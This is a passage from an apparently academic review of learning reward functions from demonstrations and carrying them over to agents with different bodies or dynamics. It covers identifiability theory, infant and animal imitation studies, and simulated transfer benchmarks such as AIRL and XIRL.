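where $q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the temperature $T$ sets the size of the bonus. At a temperature of 1, an expert with two options picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other. The frequencies therefore show how strongly the expert prefers an action, while a perfect expert shows only which action is best. If the reward depends on states and actions alone, and the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left.

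An example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that even this kind of expert may reveal almost nothing. The example has two places, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in place 1. Its discount factor is 0.9 and its temperature is 1. The learner watches it in two training worlds. In the first, the expert lands in place 0 at the next step with a probability of 75%, whichever action it takes. In the second, this probability is 25%, except that choosing action 0 in place 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

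In the first world, the expert chooses at random because its choices make no difference. An expert who *lost* 1 for each step in place 1 would do the same. In the second world, if $\beta$ is 0.01, the real expert chooses action 1 in place 0 about 50.2% of the time, and the opposite expert does so about 49.8% of the time. An observer would need to watch well over 100,000 of these choices to tell the two apart with 95% confidence. A learner with fewer demonstrations could easily infer a reward of the wrong sign.

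Now the agent moves to a world where its choices matter. In place 0, action 0 keeps it there and action 1 takes it to place 1, which it can never leave. It starts in either place with equal probability. The table shows how well it does with each of three rewards that all fit the demonstrations well. The table's values include the bonus for unpredictable choices.

| Reward the agent uses | Chance of leaving place 0 at each step | Intended value | Suboptimality |
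|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: 1 for each step in place 1 | 79% | 16.20 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 50% | 16.02 | 0.18 |
| Opposite: −1 for each step in place 1 | 4% | 11.39 | 4.81 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a suboptimality of 4.81, which matches the new world as described here but not as printed in their example and its appendix. In the printed version, action 0 leads from place 1 back to place 0, and every other combination of place and action leads to place 1. That would give a suboptimality of about 1.14.

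A demonstrator's body limits what its behaviour can reveal about its preferences. If a person cannot reach the top shelf, watching them put away dishes doesn't show whether they would like some dishes to go there. A taller robot that learns from this person could reach the shelf, but it couldn't tell from the demonstrations whether to use it.

However, an expert's random actions can be informative if the expert could have acted differently. Villin and colleagues ran an experiment with mazes, some of which had no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random. The learner could infer from this that the expert had no preference among the places it could reach, so these unsolvable mazes were among the most useful.

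The learner also needs an accurate model of the demonstrator's body. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's model of the demonstrator's dynamics is even slightly wrong, nothing can guarantee that the error in the learned reward is below 0.5 on their scale. They describe two rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. This matters for robots that learn from people, because nobody has an exact model of how a human arm moves.

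### When a reward does transfer

The simplest remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the state. The cart's learner could then no longer explain the expert's behaviour with a reward for steering left. Fu and colleagues used this idea in *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* in 2018. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) explains that the method trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and splits the classifier's score into a reward part and a potential-shaping part. The aim is a *disentangled* reward, which has the same optimal policy as the intended reward under every set of dynamics in question.

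If both the intended and the learned reward depend only on the state, they can differ only by

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s),$$

where $f$ is some function of the state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over next states. The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of $f$ over next states must be the same for every action. At the fork, this means that $f$ has the same value in the kitchen and in the cellar. If nothing happens by chance, and a chain of such forks connects all the states, then $f$ is the same everywhere. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which does no harm unless the agent can end the run early.

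This result needs several assumptions. The intended reward must depend only on the state, which excludes goals such as saving energy or handling plates gently, unless the state includes the energy used or the grip force. Training must find a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. The dynamics must also satisfy Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition, which requires that a function of the current state and a function of the next state can be separated when only their sum is known. Zhang and colleagues report that critics find this condition too idealised and question the proof that training reaches the right solution, and that some later studies found poor transfer.

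Limiting rewards to states does not help when the demonstrator has no influence. In the example with two places, the intended reward and its opposite both depend only on the state, and both fit the expert's behavior. Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, $\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $\mathbf{P}$ holds the expert's transition probabilities between states, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. They present it as necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant. But it can't be sufficient, because the example's first training world meets it and the learner there cannot recover even the sign of the reward.

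Zhang and colleagues also use random matrix theory to argue that large worlds almost always satisfy their condition. In the basic case, they draw the transition probabilities at random in a way that lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, which a robot can't do.

Another remedy is to collect comparisons, in which a person sees two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that if the person errs more often when the two are close in value, unlimited comparisons of all possible pieces determine the reward for everything the old body can do. This works because the frequency of errors shows how far apart the two values are. In the example with A and B, the person could directly compare arriving at A with arriving at B, which would separate rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of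 10 and −8. But the reward for outcomes that the old body cannot produce remains undetermined, and a new body may make those outcomes possible.

A learner can also watch experts who share one goal but act under different dynamics. An expert whose cart has crossed cables would steer right at the fork, and this rules out the reward for steering left. Rolland and colleagues gave a test in 2022 for whether two sets of dynamics, $P^0$ and $P^1$, are different enough:

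$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} E-\gamma P^0 & E-\gamma P^1\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

Each $P$ is a matrix of next-state probabilities for each state and action, and $E$ is a matrix that assigns each state's potential to all of its actions. The columns of $E - \gamma P^0$ span all the changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour under $P^0$ unchanged, and the columns of $E - \gamma P^1$ do the same for $P^1$. Adding a constant to the reward never changes either expert's behaviour. If the *rank condition* holds, no other change leaves both experts' behaviour the same, so the learner can recover the reward up to a constant.

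This condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. The example with two places satisfies the condition for every $\beta$ above zero, but the learner can still get the sign wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*, which measure how much two sets of undetectable changes differ in direction. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle between the sets after the constants are removed.

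To see why the angle matters, imagine that each expert's demonstrations confine the intended reward to a long strip on a map. The strip has some width because the data are limited. Two strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a small patch, but two that are almost parallel overlap over a long distance, and the learned reward can then be far from the intended one. If the learned reward makes both experts suboptimal by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, its suboptimality under any dynamics is at most

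$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Compared with a right angle, the bound is about 66 times as large at 10 degrees and about 6,600 times as large at 1 degree.

The constants also make the bound very loose. With the discount factor, temperature and rewards from the two-place example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's explicit formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{17}$, even at a right angle. No realistic number of demonstrations could offset a factor this large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but stress that the bound describes the worst case and might be improved.

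In their simulations, transfer did improve as the angle increased. They used a grid in which wind sometimes pushed the agent one extra cell. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger wind made the two experts' dynamics more different, which increased the angle. The learned reward then worked better in two new settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions swapped.

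Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from a single expert transfers with limited loss to dynamics close enough to the original, as measured by the largest principal angle. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even the smallest change in dynamics removes the guarantee, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accept a small loss, limit the size of the rewards and do not let them depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and measure error relative to that size, so they count a tiny reward and its opposite as maximally different, even though confusing the two would lose very little reward.

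### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If different dynamics reveal different things about a reward, a learner can save effort by choosing which settings to watch the expert in. Villin and colleagues propose a method for this, suited to situations where the setting is easy to change but demonstrations are expensive. An example is a laboratory that can swap the objects on a table but has to pay a skilled operator.

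The method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. For each set, it then calculates how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward were slightly different. It collects the next demonstration under the set where these changes would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest suboptimality across the available dynamics. After this initial phase, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds of demonstrations. Having more sets of dynamics available lengthens the initial phase but does not change this rate.

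For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It measures how much the new body depends on parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. If every available setting keeps the top shelf out of the expert's reach, this term covers whatever the new robot could gain or lose by using the shelf. Removing the term requires adding a setting where the expert can reach the shelf.

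In the experiment with mazes, the learner could choose from 100 layouts. When it actively selected mazes, 20 demonstrations reduced suboptimality to a level that took 100 demonstrations when it went through the mazes in turn. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the version that achieved it skipped the initial phase on which the proof depends. The version with that phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing among dynamics brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

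The method has so far worked only in small simulated worlds where the learner can list every state, and it assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Someone must also solve the correspondence problem before the method can choose between a human demonstrator and a robot.

### Whether a learner's biases remove the danger

The impossibility theorems show that bad rewards exist among those that fit the data, but not that a learning algorithm will return one. Real algorithms tend to favour small or simple rewards, so one given only the average of 1 would probably return rewards of 1 and 1 rather than −5,049 and 5,051.

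Skalse and Abate agree that restrictions can help. Rewards cannot be redistributed over next states if they may not depend on the next state, and potential shaping is impossible if a reward function may reward only a single transition. These restrictions work only if the intended reward satisfies them and the learner always returns a reward that does too. A softer version needs only a set that probably contains the intended reward. If that probability is 95% and the learner picks from the set whenever it can, any guarantee that holds within the set holds overall with a probability of at least 95%.

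However, ruling out one kind of ambiguity can leave another. Rewards that depend on states and actions are immune to redistribution, but they include the reward for steering left.

The example with two places shows how much a bias can help. A learner that prefers small rewards would choose a reward of zero everywhere, which fits the demonstrations about as well as the opposite reward does. The agent would then act at random in the new world and lose 0.18 instead of 4.81. This loss is small partly because the agent only has to reach place 1 once to stay there for good. If place 1 were somewhere the expert wanted to avoid, the agent would lose 0.84 of a best possible 8.68 by acting at random. A preference for simple rewards would not help, because the opposite reward is just as simple as the intended one.

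A learner's bias can also lead it to the wrong rewards, and the demonstrations cannot correct this. If the intended rewards are 10 for A and −8 for B, a learner that prefers small rewards will still choose 1 and 1, and the new body will lose 8 each time it takes the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* similarly argues that when the agent can reach very different states in the new setting than in the old one, the usefulness of the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's bias. So whoever chooses the learning algorithm in effect chooses part of the goal for situations the demonstrator never faced.

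There is some evidence that the ambiguity causes trouble even when no adversary picks the reward. Villin and colleagues trained ordinary learning methods on 100 demonstrations in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They then tested each method on 1,000 new sets of dynamics and recorded its largest suboptimality. In one series of tests, this was 0.182 for a reward learned under a single set of dynamics and about 0.03 for rewards learned under ten diverse sets. Copying the expert's policy from a single set did better than learning a reward from it, at 0.150, which goes against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. But the figures describe the worst of 1,000 cases, and random worlds lack the regularities of physical ones, such as nearby positions behaving alike.

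Zhang and colleagues instead blame poor transfer on unstable training. They recommend one reinforcement learning algorithm for recovering the reward and a different one for training the new agent on it. If they are right, some apparent failures of transfer are failures of optimisation, which better training could fix. An experimenter can check for this by using the learned reward to score both the intended behaviour and the new agent's behaviour. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the agent has not learned to maximise its reward, and more training may help. If the agent's behaviour scores higher, the fault lies in the reward, and training the agent better on it would not restore the intended goal.

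## Experiments with infants and animals

To study what infants and chimpanzees learn from a demonstration, psychologists stage one in which the movement, the result and the apparent aim differ, then hand over the object and record what the learner does. They rely on behaviour because they cannot extract a reward function from the learner and use it to score two behaviours, as an engineer can with a learned reward. A child who watches a hand slip off a toy and then pulls the toy apart has not copied the movement. The method can show which feature of an act the learner copied but not how the learner chose it, and the best-known results all have rival explanations.

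### Failed attempts by people and machines

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Meltzoff tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell-shaped toy that comes apart, a box with a buzzer that a stick can set off, and a string of beads that fits into a cylinder. Ten children saw an adult complete an act with each object, such as putting the beads into the cylinder. Another ten saw him try three times and fail, for example by dropping the beads just outside the cylinder. Ten more saw him handle the objects without attempting the acts, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

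The children who had seen only failures completed 80% of the acts, compared with 76% for those who had seen successes, 20% for those who had seen irrelevant handling and 24% for those who had seen no demonstration. The children could copy pointless movements, and nine of the ten in the handling group did so at least once, for instance by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Meltzoff concludes that the children who saw failures re-enacted what the adult was trying to do. He leaves open whether they thought about the adult's mind or only took the act to have a goal.

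*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes a related experiment in which adults pulled apart an oversized barbell by hand. The children could not grip the end as the adults had, so some held one end in both hands, clasped the other between their knees and pulled. These children pursued the same goal with a different movement, much as an engineer would want a robot with a different gripper to do.

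Meltzoff's result may have a simpler explanation. A failed attempt brings the relevant parts of an object close together, and a child who sees beads touch the rim of a cylinder may work out where beads can go without considering what the adult wants. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, tested this with copies of Meltzoff's objects and forty 19-month-olds in four groups of ten. One group saw each object only in its initial state and then in its final state, while a screen hid the adult's actions in between.

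| What the children saw | Target acts within 20 seconds | Target acts as the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Successful acts | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% |
| Initial and final states only | 48% | 26% |
| Irrelevant handling | 25% | 12% |

Over the full 20 seconds, the top three groups did not differ significantly, so the children may not have needed to see anyone try. But the 48% was not significantly above the 25% either, and groups of ten are too small to settle the question. The children's first actions are a bigger problem for Meltzoff's reading, because those who had seen failures usually did something other than the target act first, which suggests that they found some of the target acts by exploring.

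The simpler explanation does not easily account for Meltzoff's second experiment, however. Sixty 18-month-olds watched either a woman's hand or a mechanical pincer slip off the ends of the dumbbell, in closely matched movements. Of the 30 who watched the woman, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% of the 30 who watched the machine. If the children had learned only from what happened to the object, the two groups should have pulled it apart about equally often. Both groups watched for more than 98% of the demonstration, so inattention does not explain the gap.

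Meltzoff takes this as evidence that 18-month-olds see goals in the behaviour of people but not of things. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so we cannot tell whether the children saw no goal in its movements or were unwilling to copy a machine.

Later studies replaced the pincer with robots. The psychologist Shoji Itakura showed toddlers videos of a robot that failed to complete an action. He reports in an article from Ritsumeikan University that the toddlers completed the action only if the robot had made eye contact with a social partner. In *Development of Mentalizing and Communication*, he concludes that children attribute intentions to a robot only when it behaves like a human and gives social signals such as gaze. Meltzoff's division between people and things may therefore depend on whether the demonstrator gives such signals. Eye contact could also have a simpler effect,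 such as making the demonstration more interesting to watch.

Infants' responses to robots also depend on the test. According to the 2024 review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, infants can identify a humanoid robot's goals from 6.5 months. Twelve-month-olds follow a robot's gaze, but they do not expect an object to appear where it is looking, although they do expect this with a person. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Infants’ Prediction of Humanoid Robot’s Goal-Directed Action*, point out that the studies in which infants failed to anticipate a robot's goal had mostly used mechanical arms. In all this work the machine is the demonstrator and the child is the learner, so the results give no direct evidence of what a machine would learn from a person's movements.

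### The lamp and the forehead

A demonstrator can also have the same kind of body as the learner but face a constraint that the learner does not. The standard test uses a lamp that lights up when someone presses it. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) recount its history in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. In 1988, Meltzoff showed twelve 14-month-olds an adult who lit the lamp with his forehead. A week later, eight of them used their own foreheads, while none of the infants in the control groups did.

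Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked in 2002 why infants would copy an adult who lights a lamp with her forehead when using a hand is easier. An adult showed the action to 27 infants aged 14 months. For 13 of them, her hands lay free on the table. For the other 14, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants in the hands-free group used their heads, compared with 21% in the hands-occupied group. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands.

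Gergely and colleagues explain the difference as an inference about why the adult used her head. If her hands were free and she still used her head, doing so must offer some advantage, so it is worth copying. If her hands were busy, she had to use her head, and an infant with free hands can ignore that detail. Psychologists call this *rational imitation*. If this explanation is right, infants carry a goal from one situation to another by separating what the adult wanted from what her circumstances forced her to do.

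In 2011, Paulus and colleagues proposed a different explanation, *motor resonance*, in which infants copy an action more readily when it matches something their own bodies do. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads put their hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands had the same posture, but the adult in the blanket did not.

Heimann and colleagues describe conditions that Paulus and colleagues added to separate the two explanations. In one, the adult rested her hands on the table with a ball in each, so her hands were occupied but her posture matched the infants'. In another, she held her empty hands in the air. Infants copied the head action more often when she held the balls, although the inference account predicts the opposite. In a follow-up study, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it with their heads without supporting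 themselves, and the adult's posture then made no difference. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) object in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the 2011 results have other possible explanations.

One of these is distraction. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue that an adult who suddenly wraps her whole upper body in a blanket is a strange sight, and that infants who stare at the blanket take in less of the head action. They tested 58 infants in four conditions, two of which set the accounts against each other:

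| Demonstration | Infants who used their heads | Inference predicts | Motor resonance predicts | Distraction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) | Many | Many | Many |
| Hands holding a blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) | Few | Few | Few |
| Hands holding a blanket that the adult had already worn during five minutes of play | 11 of 15 (73%) | Few | Few | Many |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) | Many | Many | Few |

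The familiar-blanket result is the most informative, because most infants copied the adult even though her hands were just as busy as in the ordinary blanket condition and her posture was no closer to theirs. The smiley-face result is weak, because 53% does not differ significantly from either 71% or 29%.

Beisert and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that their findings rule out the inference account. During the five minutes of play, the adult kicked a ball and got help from the parent instead of using her hands, so some infants may have concluded that doing things without hands was part of the game. An earlier study is also hard to explain by motor resonance. Heimann and colleagues report that 12-month-olds imitated selectively when the adult's hands were tied to the table, although hands in that position should match an infant's supporting posture.

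The three explanations have different implications for how well infants carry goals to new situations. An infant who infers that a detail was forced on the demonstrator drops it for that reason. If the infant was instead distracted by something more interesting, it would be just as likely to miss a step that mattered.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. In 2013, Király and colleagues found a similar gap, with 64.7% of infants copying the head action when the adult's hands were visible and 23.5% when they were covered. The gap was much smaller when the adult neither spoke to the infant nor looked at them. Király and colleagues now emphasise the adult's communication with the infant and suggest that the effect may not be about imitation as such.

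Heimann and colleagues found no gap. They tested 30 children with an average age of 16.6 months in a laboratory, and 33 with an average age of 13.3 months at home or in day care. Overall, 12 of the 26 children who saw the adult's hands used their heads, as did 17 of the 37 who saw her hands covered, or about 46% of each group. With groups of this size, the uncertainty in the difference is about 25 percentage points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with the original gap of 48 points but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

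The adult in these tests did not shiver or mention being cold, so the children may not have understood why she was holding the blanket. That could reconcile the result with the inference account. The result is no easier to explain under the rival accounts, since the blanket still changed the adult's posture and was presumably still a distraction.

The dispute remains open. Several laboratories have found the difference between free and occupied hands, but it seems to depend on details of the demonstration, and none of the three explanations fits all the results. Huber's review *Popperian Dogs* (2026) still presents the original finding as evidence that infants select the relevant parts of a demonstration.

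Huber also describes a parallel experiment with dogs. A demonstrator dog pulled a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. Dogs that watched her do this with a ball in her mouth later used their mouths, while those that saw her with an empty mouth copied the paw. Huber notes that the dogs may not have needed to know what she was thinking, because they could see the action, the result and the ball. Beisert and colleagues suspect that distraction could explain the dogs' behaviour too.

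### Needless steps on a box

In the lamp experiments, the infants could see that a hand would work as well as a head. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, varied whether learners could see which steps of a demonstration had an effect. Young wild-born chimpanzees from an African sanctuary and children aged 3 to 4 watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box, which was opaque in one condition and clear in the other. Only some of the person's actions were necessary.

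MindBlog's *What makes young kids different from young chimps?* (2006) summarises the results. The reward was behind a door on the side of the box, and tapping the top and pulling back a bolt there did nothing to release it. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees stopped taking these unnecessary steps, but the children continued. Seeing the mechanism therefore affected what the chimpanzees copied but not what the children copied, at least for these steps.

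MindBlog describes the children as less critical imitators, which assumes that the goal was only to get the reward. But if a child believed that the adult was teaching a game that starts with tapping the box, leaving out the taps would have changed the task. Researchers cannot tell what a child believed just from whether the child tapped the box. It is also difficult to attribute the difference between the children and the chimpanzees to species alone, because the demonstrator was human, so only the children were watching a member of their own species.

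In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), which used a procedure similar to Meltzoff's, chimpanzees also mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions. But *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, describes a version of the lamp test in which chimpanzees copied a person's odd way of turning on a light, provided that the person's hands had been free. Beisert and colleagues note that these chimpanzees had grown up in close contact with people. Chimpanzees can evidently copy an unusual action, so their focus on results with the clear box was not simply due to an inability to copy actions.

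### Dolphins and parrots

A chimpanzee can copy a human hand movement with its own hand, but Louis Herman's dolphins had no arms or legs with which to copy people. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a dolphin wiggling its pectoral fins when a person waved her forearms with bent elbows, and using its tail when she raised her legs out of the water or slapped the surface with them. The dolphin leapt when she propelled herself partly out of the water, and somersaulted underwater when she did.

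The dolphins matched their body parts to a person's in the same way from one action to the next, though nobody had told them which parts corresponded. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn call this reusable knowledge, since a learner with such a mapping does not have to solve the correspondence problem again for every demonstration. Because a dolphin has one tail to match a person's two legs, it could reproduce the rhythm of alternating kicks but not the alternation. Slapping the water also has no obvious purpose beyond the slap, so this example shows that an action can keep its identity in a very different body, but not that a goal can.

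Irene Pepperberg's grey parrots come closer to preserving meaning. Alex, the best known, produced recognisable speech with a vocal apparatus very different from a human's, though the sounds differed from human speech in acoustic detail. The parrots also used words to refer to objects and describe their properties, much as people do. A parrot that says a colour word unclearly, but about objects of the right colour, preserves the word's function, whereas one that says it perfectly but at random reproduces only the sound.

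The dolphins' mapping could still be a generous interpretation by the experimenters, and testing predictions would help rule that out. If legs correspond to the tail, a trainer should be able to say in advance how a dolphin will copy a leg movement it has never seen.

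## Experiments that give a learned reward to a different simulated body

In a simulation, the experimenter can write the intended reward, rather than having to work out the learner's goal from its behaviour as with infants and dolphins. The experimenter trains an expert on the intended reward, and a learner that has no access to that reward infers one from the expert's behaviour. The experimenter then freezes the inferred reward, trains a new agent with a different body on it, and scores the new agent with the intended reward. This score estimates the second term in the formula for suboptimality. To estimate the first term, the experimenter trains another agent in the new body directly on the intended reward.

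### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Several later studies repeat two tests that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, tries to separate the reward from potential shaping. They compared a version whose reward depends only on the state with one whose reward also depends on the action.

In the maze test, an agent learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so the agent had to go around the right side. Agents trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. Theory predicts the same failure for the cart that learned a reward for steering left.

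The expert in the other test was an "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues changed the body by disabling and shrinking its two front legs, then trained a new agent in the damaged body. With the state-only reward, the new ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. The healthy ant ran sideways, so the new ant had not copied this gait. A policy copied directly from the healthy ant did not move the damaged one forward and scored −58.8.

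*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Boots and Yip, 2018) and *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeated both tests. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| Reward used to train the new agent | Maze, Qureshi and colleagues | Maze, *Weighted Maximum Entropy* | Ant, Fu and colleagues | Ant, Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, *Weighted Maximum Entropy* |
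|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −4.98 | not reported | 315.5 | 432.7 | not reported |
| Learned, state only | −8.07 | −8.87 | 130.3 | 175.5 | 111.7 |
| Learned, state and action | −19.28 | −28.75 | did not move forward | 46.1 | −15.8 |

The state-only reward did better in every comparison. But in both studies that compared it with the intended reward on the disabled ant, it led to only about 41% of the score that the intended reward did.

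Part of the shortfall arises because a reward that depends only on the state cannot include the intended reward's penalty for high joint torques. Qureshi and colleagues report that, without this penalty, the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their own method learns a reward that depends on both states and actions, and encourages the agent to keep as much influence over its surroundings as possible. It scored 348 on the disabled ant, about 81% of the score with the intended reward.

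Some of the shortfall may come from training. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt AIRL around a newer learning algorithm, SAC, and found that this version performed poorly even in the original bodies, despite extensive tuning. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) also used SAC. Its learned reward worked in the changed maze, though results varied widely between runs, and failed on the disabled ant. These failures fit the advice of Zhang and colleagues, who learn the reward with another algorithm, PPO, and use SAC only to train the new agent.

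Arnob suggests another explanation. In the original test, Fu and colleagues enlarged the ant's hind legs when they shrank the front ones, which may have made crawling easier to learn. If so, the result might not extend to other kinds of damage.

An experimenter can also train a new agent in the old body to separate the effect of a new body from the effect of retraining. Ni and colleagues did this with their method, which learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. A new agent in a healthy ant reached 82% of the expert's score. In the disabled ant, the method scored 141.1, 45% of the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues obtained with the intended reward. The change of body therefore seems to have lowered the score more than retraining did, although the second percentage compares agents trained by different laboratories.

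The score for the intended reward is only an estimate of what a body can do. When Arnob trained the disabled ant on the intended reward with SAC, it scored 1,089, more than three times what Fu and colleagues reported. A better algorithm might also raise the score for the learned reward, so the 41% depends on both the reward and the training method.

### How XIRL turns videos into a reward

In these tests, the old and new bodies share a list of state variables, but a robot that watches videos of people has no such list. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a reward from videos of several different bodies doing the same task. It does not need a record of the demonstrators' actions or manual labels showing which moments in two videos correspond.

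XIRL first trains an *encoder*, a neural network that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers called an *embedding*. The training method, *temporal cycle-consistency*, picks a frame from one video, finds the most similar point in another video, and then finds the frame in the first video that is most similar to that point. If the encoder represents the task well, this should be the original frame.

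Let $v_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ in the first video and $w_k$ the embedding of frame $k$ in the second. The matching point in the second video is a weighted average of its frames,

$$\tilde w = \sum_k \alpha_k w_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert v_t - w_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert v_t - w_j\rVert^2}},$$

so frames that resemble $v_t$ count for more. The return trip weights the frames of the first video in the same way, by their similarity to $\tilde w$, and averages their frame numbers. If this average is $\mu$, the error is $(\mu - t)^2$. Training adjusts the encoder to make the error small across many pairs of videos.

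As a made-up example with one number per embedding, suppose a fast robot finishes in three frames with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and a slow one finishes in five frames with embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The fast robot's second frame matches the point 2 in the slow video, and matching that point back to the fast video gives frame 2, with no error. If the encoder instead gave every frame of the slow video the embedding 0, matching back would give about frame 1.02, for a squared error of 0.96. The encoder therefore has to represent something that changes in the same order in both videos, whatever their speed.

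XIRL then averages the embeddings of the final frames of all the demonstrations to get a *goal embedding* $g$. The reward for a state is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the embedding of the current image and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant based on how far the demonstrations' first frames are from the goal. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to resemble a finished task. An agent with a new body can then learn by trial and error, with the encoder and the goal embedding frozen.

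This reward depends only on the current image, so it cannot reward a particular motor command, such as steering left, or penalise anything the image does not show, such as excessive grip force. If the camera pointed only at the table, dishes on the floor would receive the same reward as dishes on the counter.

### Results with one body held out

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a two-dimensional simulated sweeping task. An agent has to push three blocks into a zone at the top of a square workspace, and the intended reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone at the end. The agent has one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. For each body, they collected 1,000 successful demonstrations from an agent trained on the intended reward. They then trained the encoder on the demonstrations from three bodies and used the resulting reward to train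 an agent with the fourth.

The bodies need different strategies. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move one block at a time. The gripper's demonstrations were on average 2.3 times as long as the long stick's. A reward based only on a single sweep would therefore give the gripper little help.

XIRL trained all four held-out bodies better than the other learned rewards in the comparison, including one that assumed every body works at the same speed and one that used a classifier to recognise finished tasks. XIRL's agents also learned at least as quickly as agents trained on the intended reward, because that reward stays at zero until a block reaches the zone, while XIRL's rises on the way there.

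Success with the long stick, which makes the task easiest, is weaker evidence than success with the others. When Zakka and colleagues tried an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, without any of the task's videos, it did fairly well with the long stick but poorly with the medium stick. The agents also received the exact positions of the blocks, an advantage that a physical robot would lack, and the images were used only to calculate the reward.

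In a further test, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck, using a reward learned from real videos of human hands. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the simulator's own, which it received only for success. The learned reward also did better than an earlier method that required people to label matching frames. However, Zakka and colleagues took that method's scores from its original publication, which used a different version of the learning algorithm.

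These tests show that one visible result can carry over between bodies that reach it in different ways. They could not detect many changes of meaning, because the intended reward only counts blocks in a zone. It doesn't penalize damage or wasted effort, and it penalizes misplacing a block no more than leaving it alone. An agent that scores well has little opportunity to do something harmful instead.

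### Demonstrations that include failures

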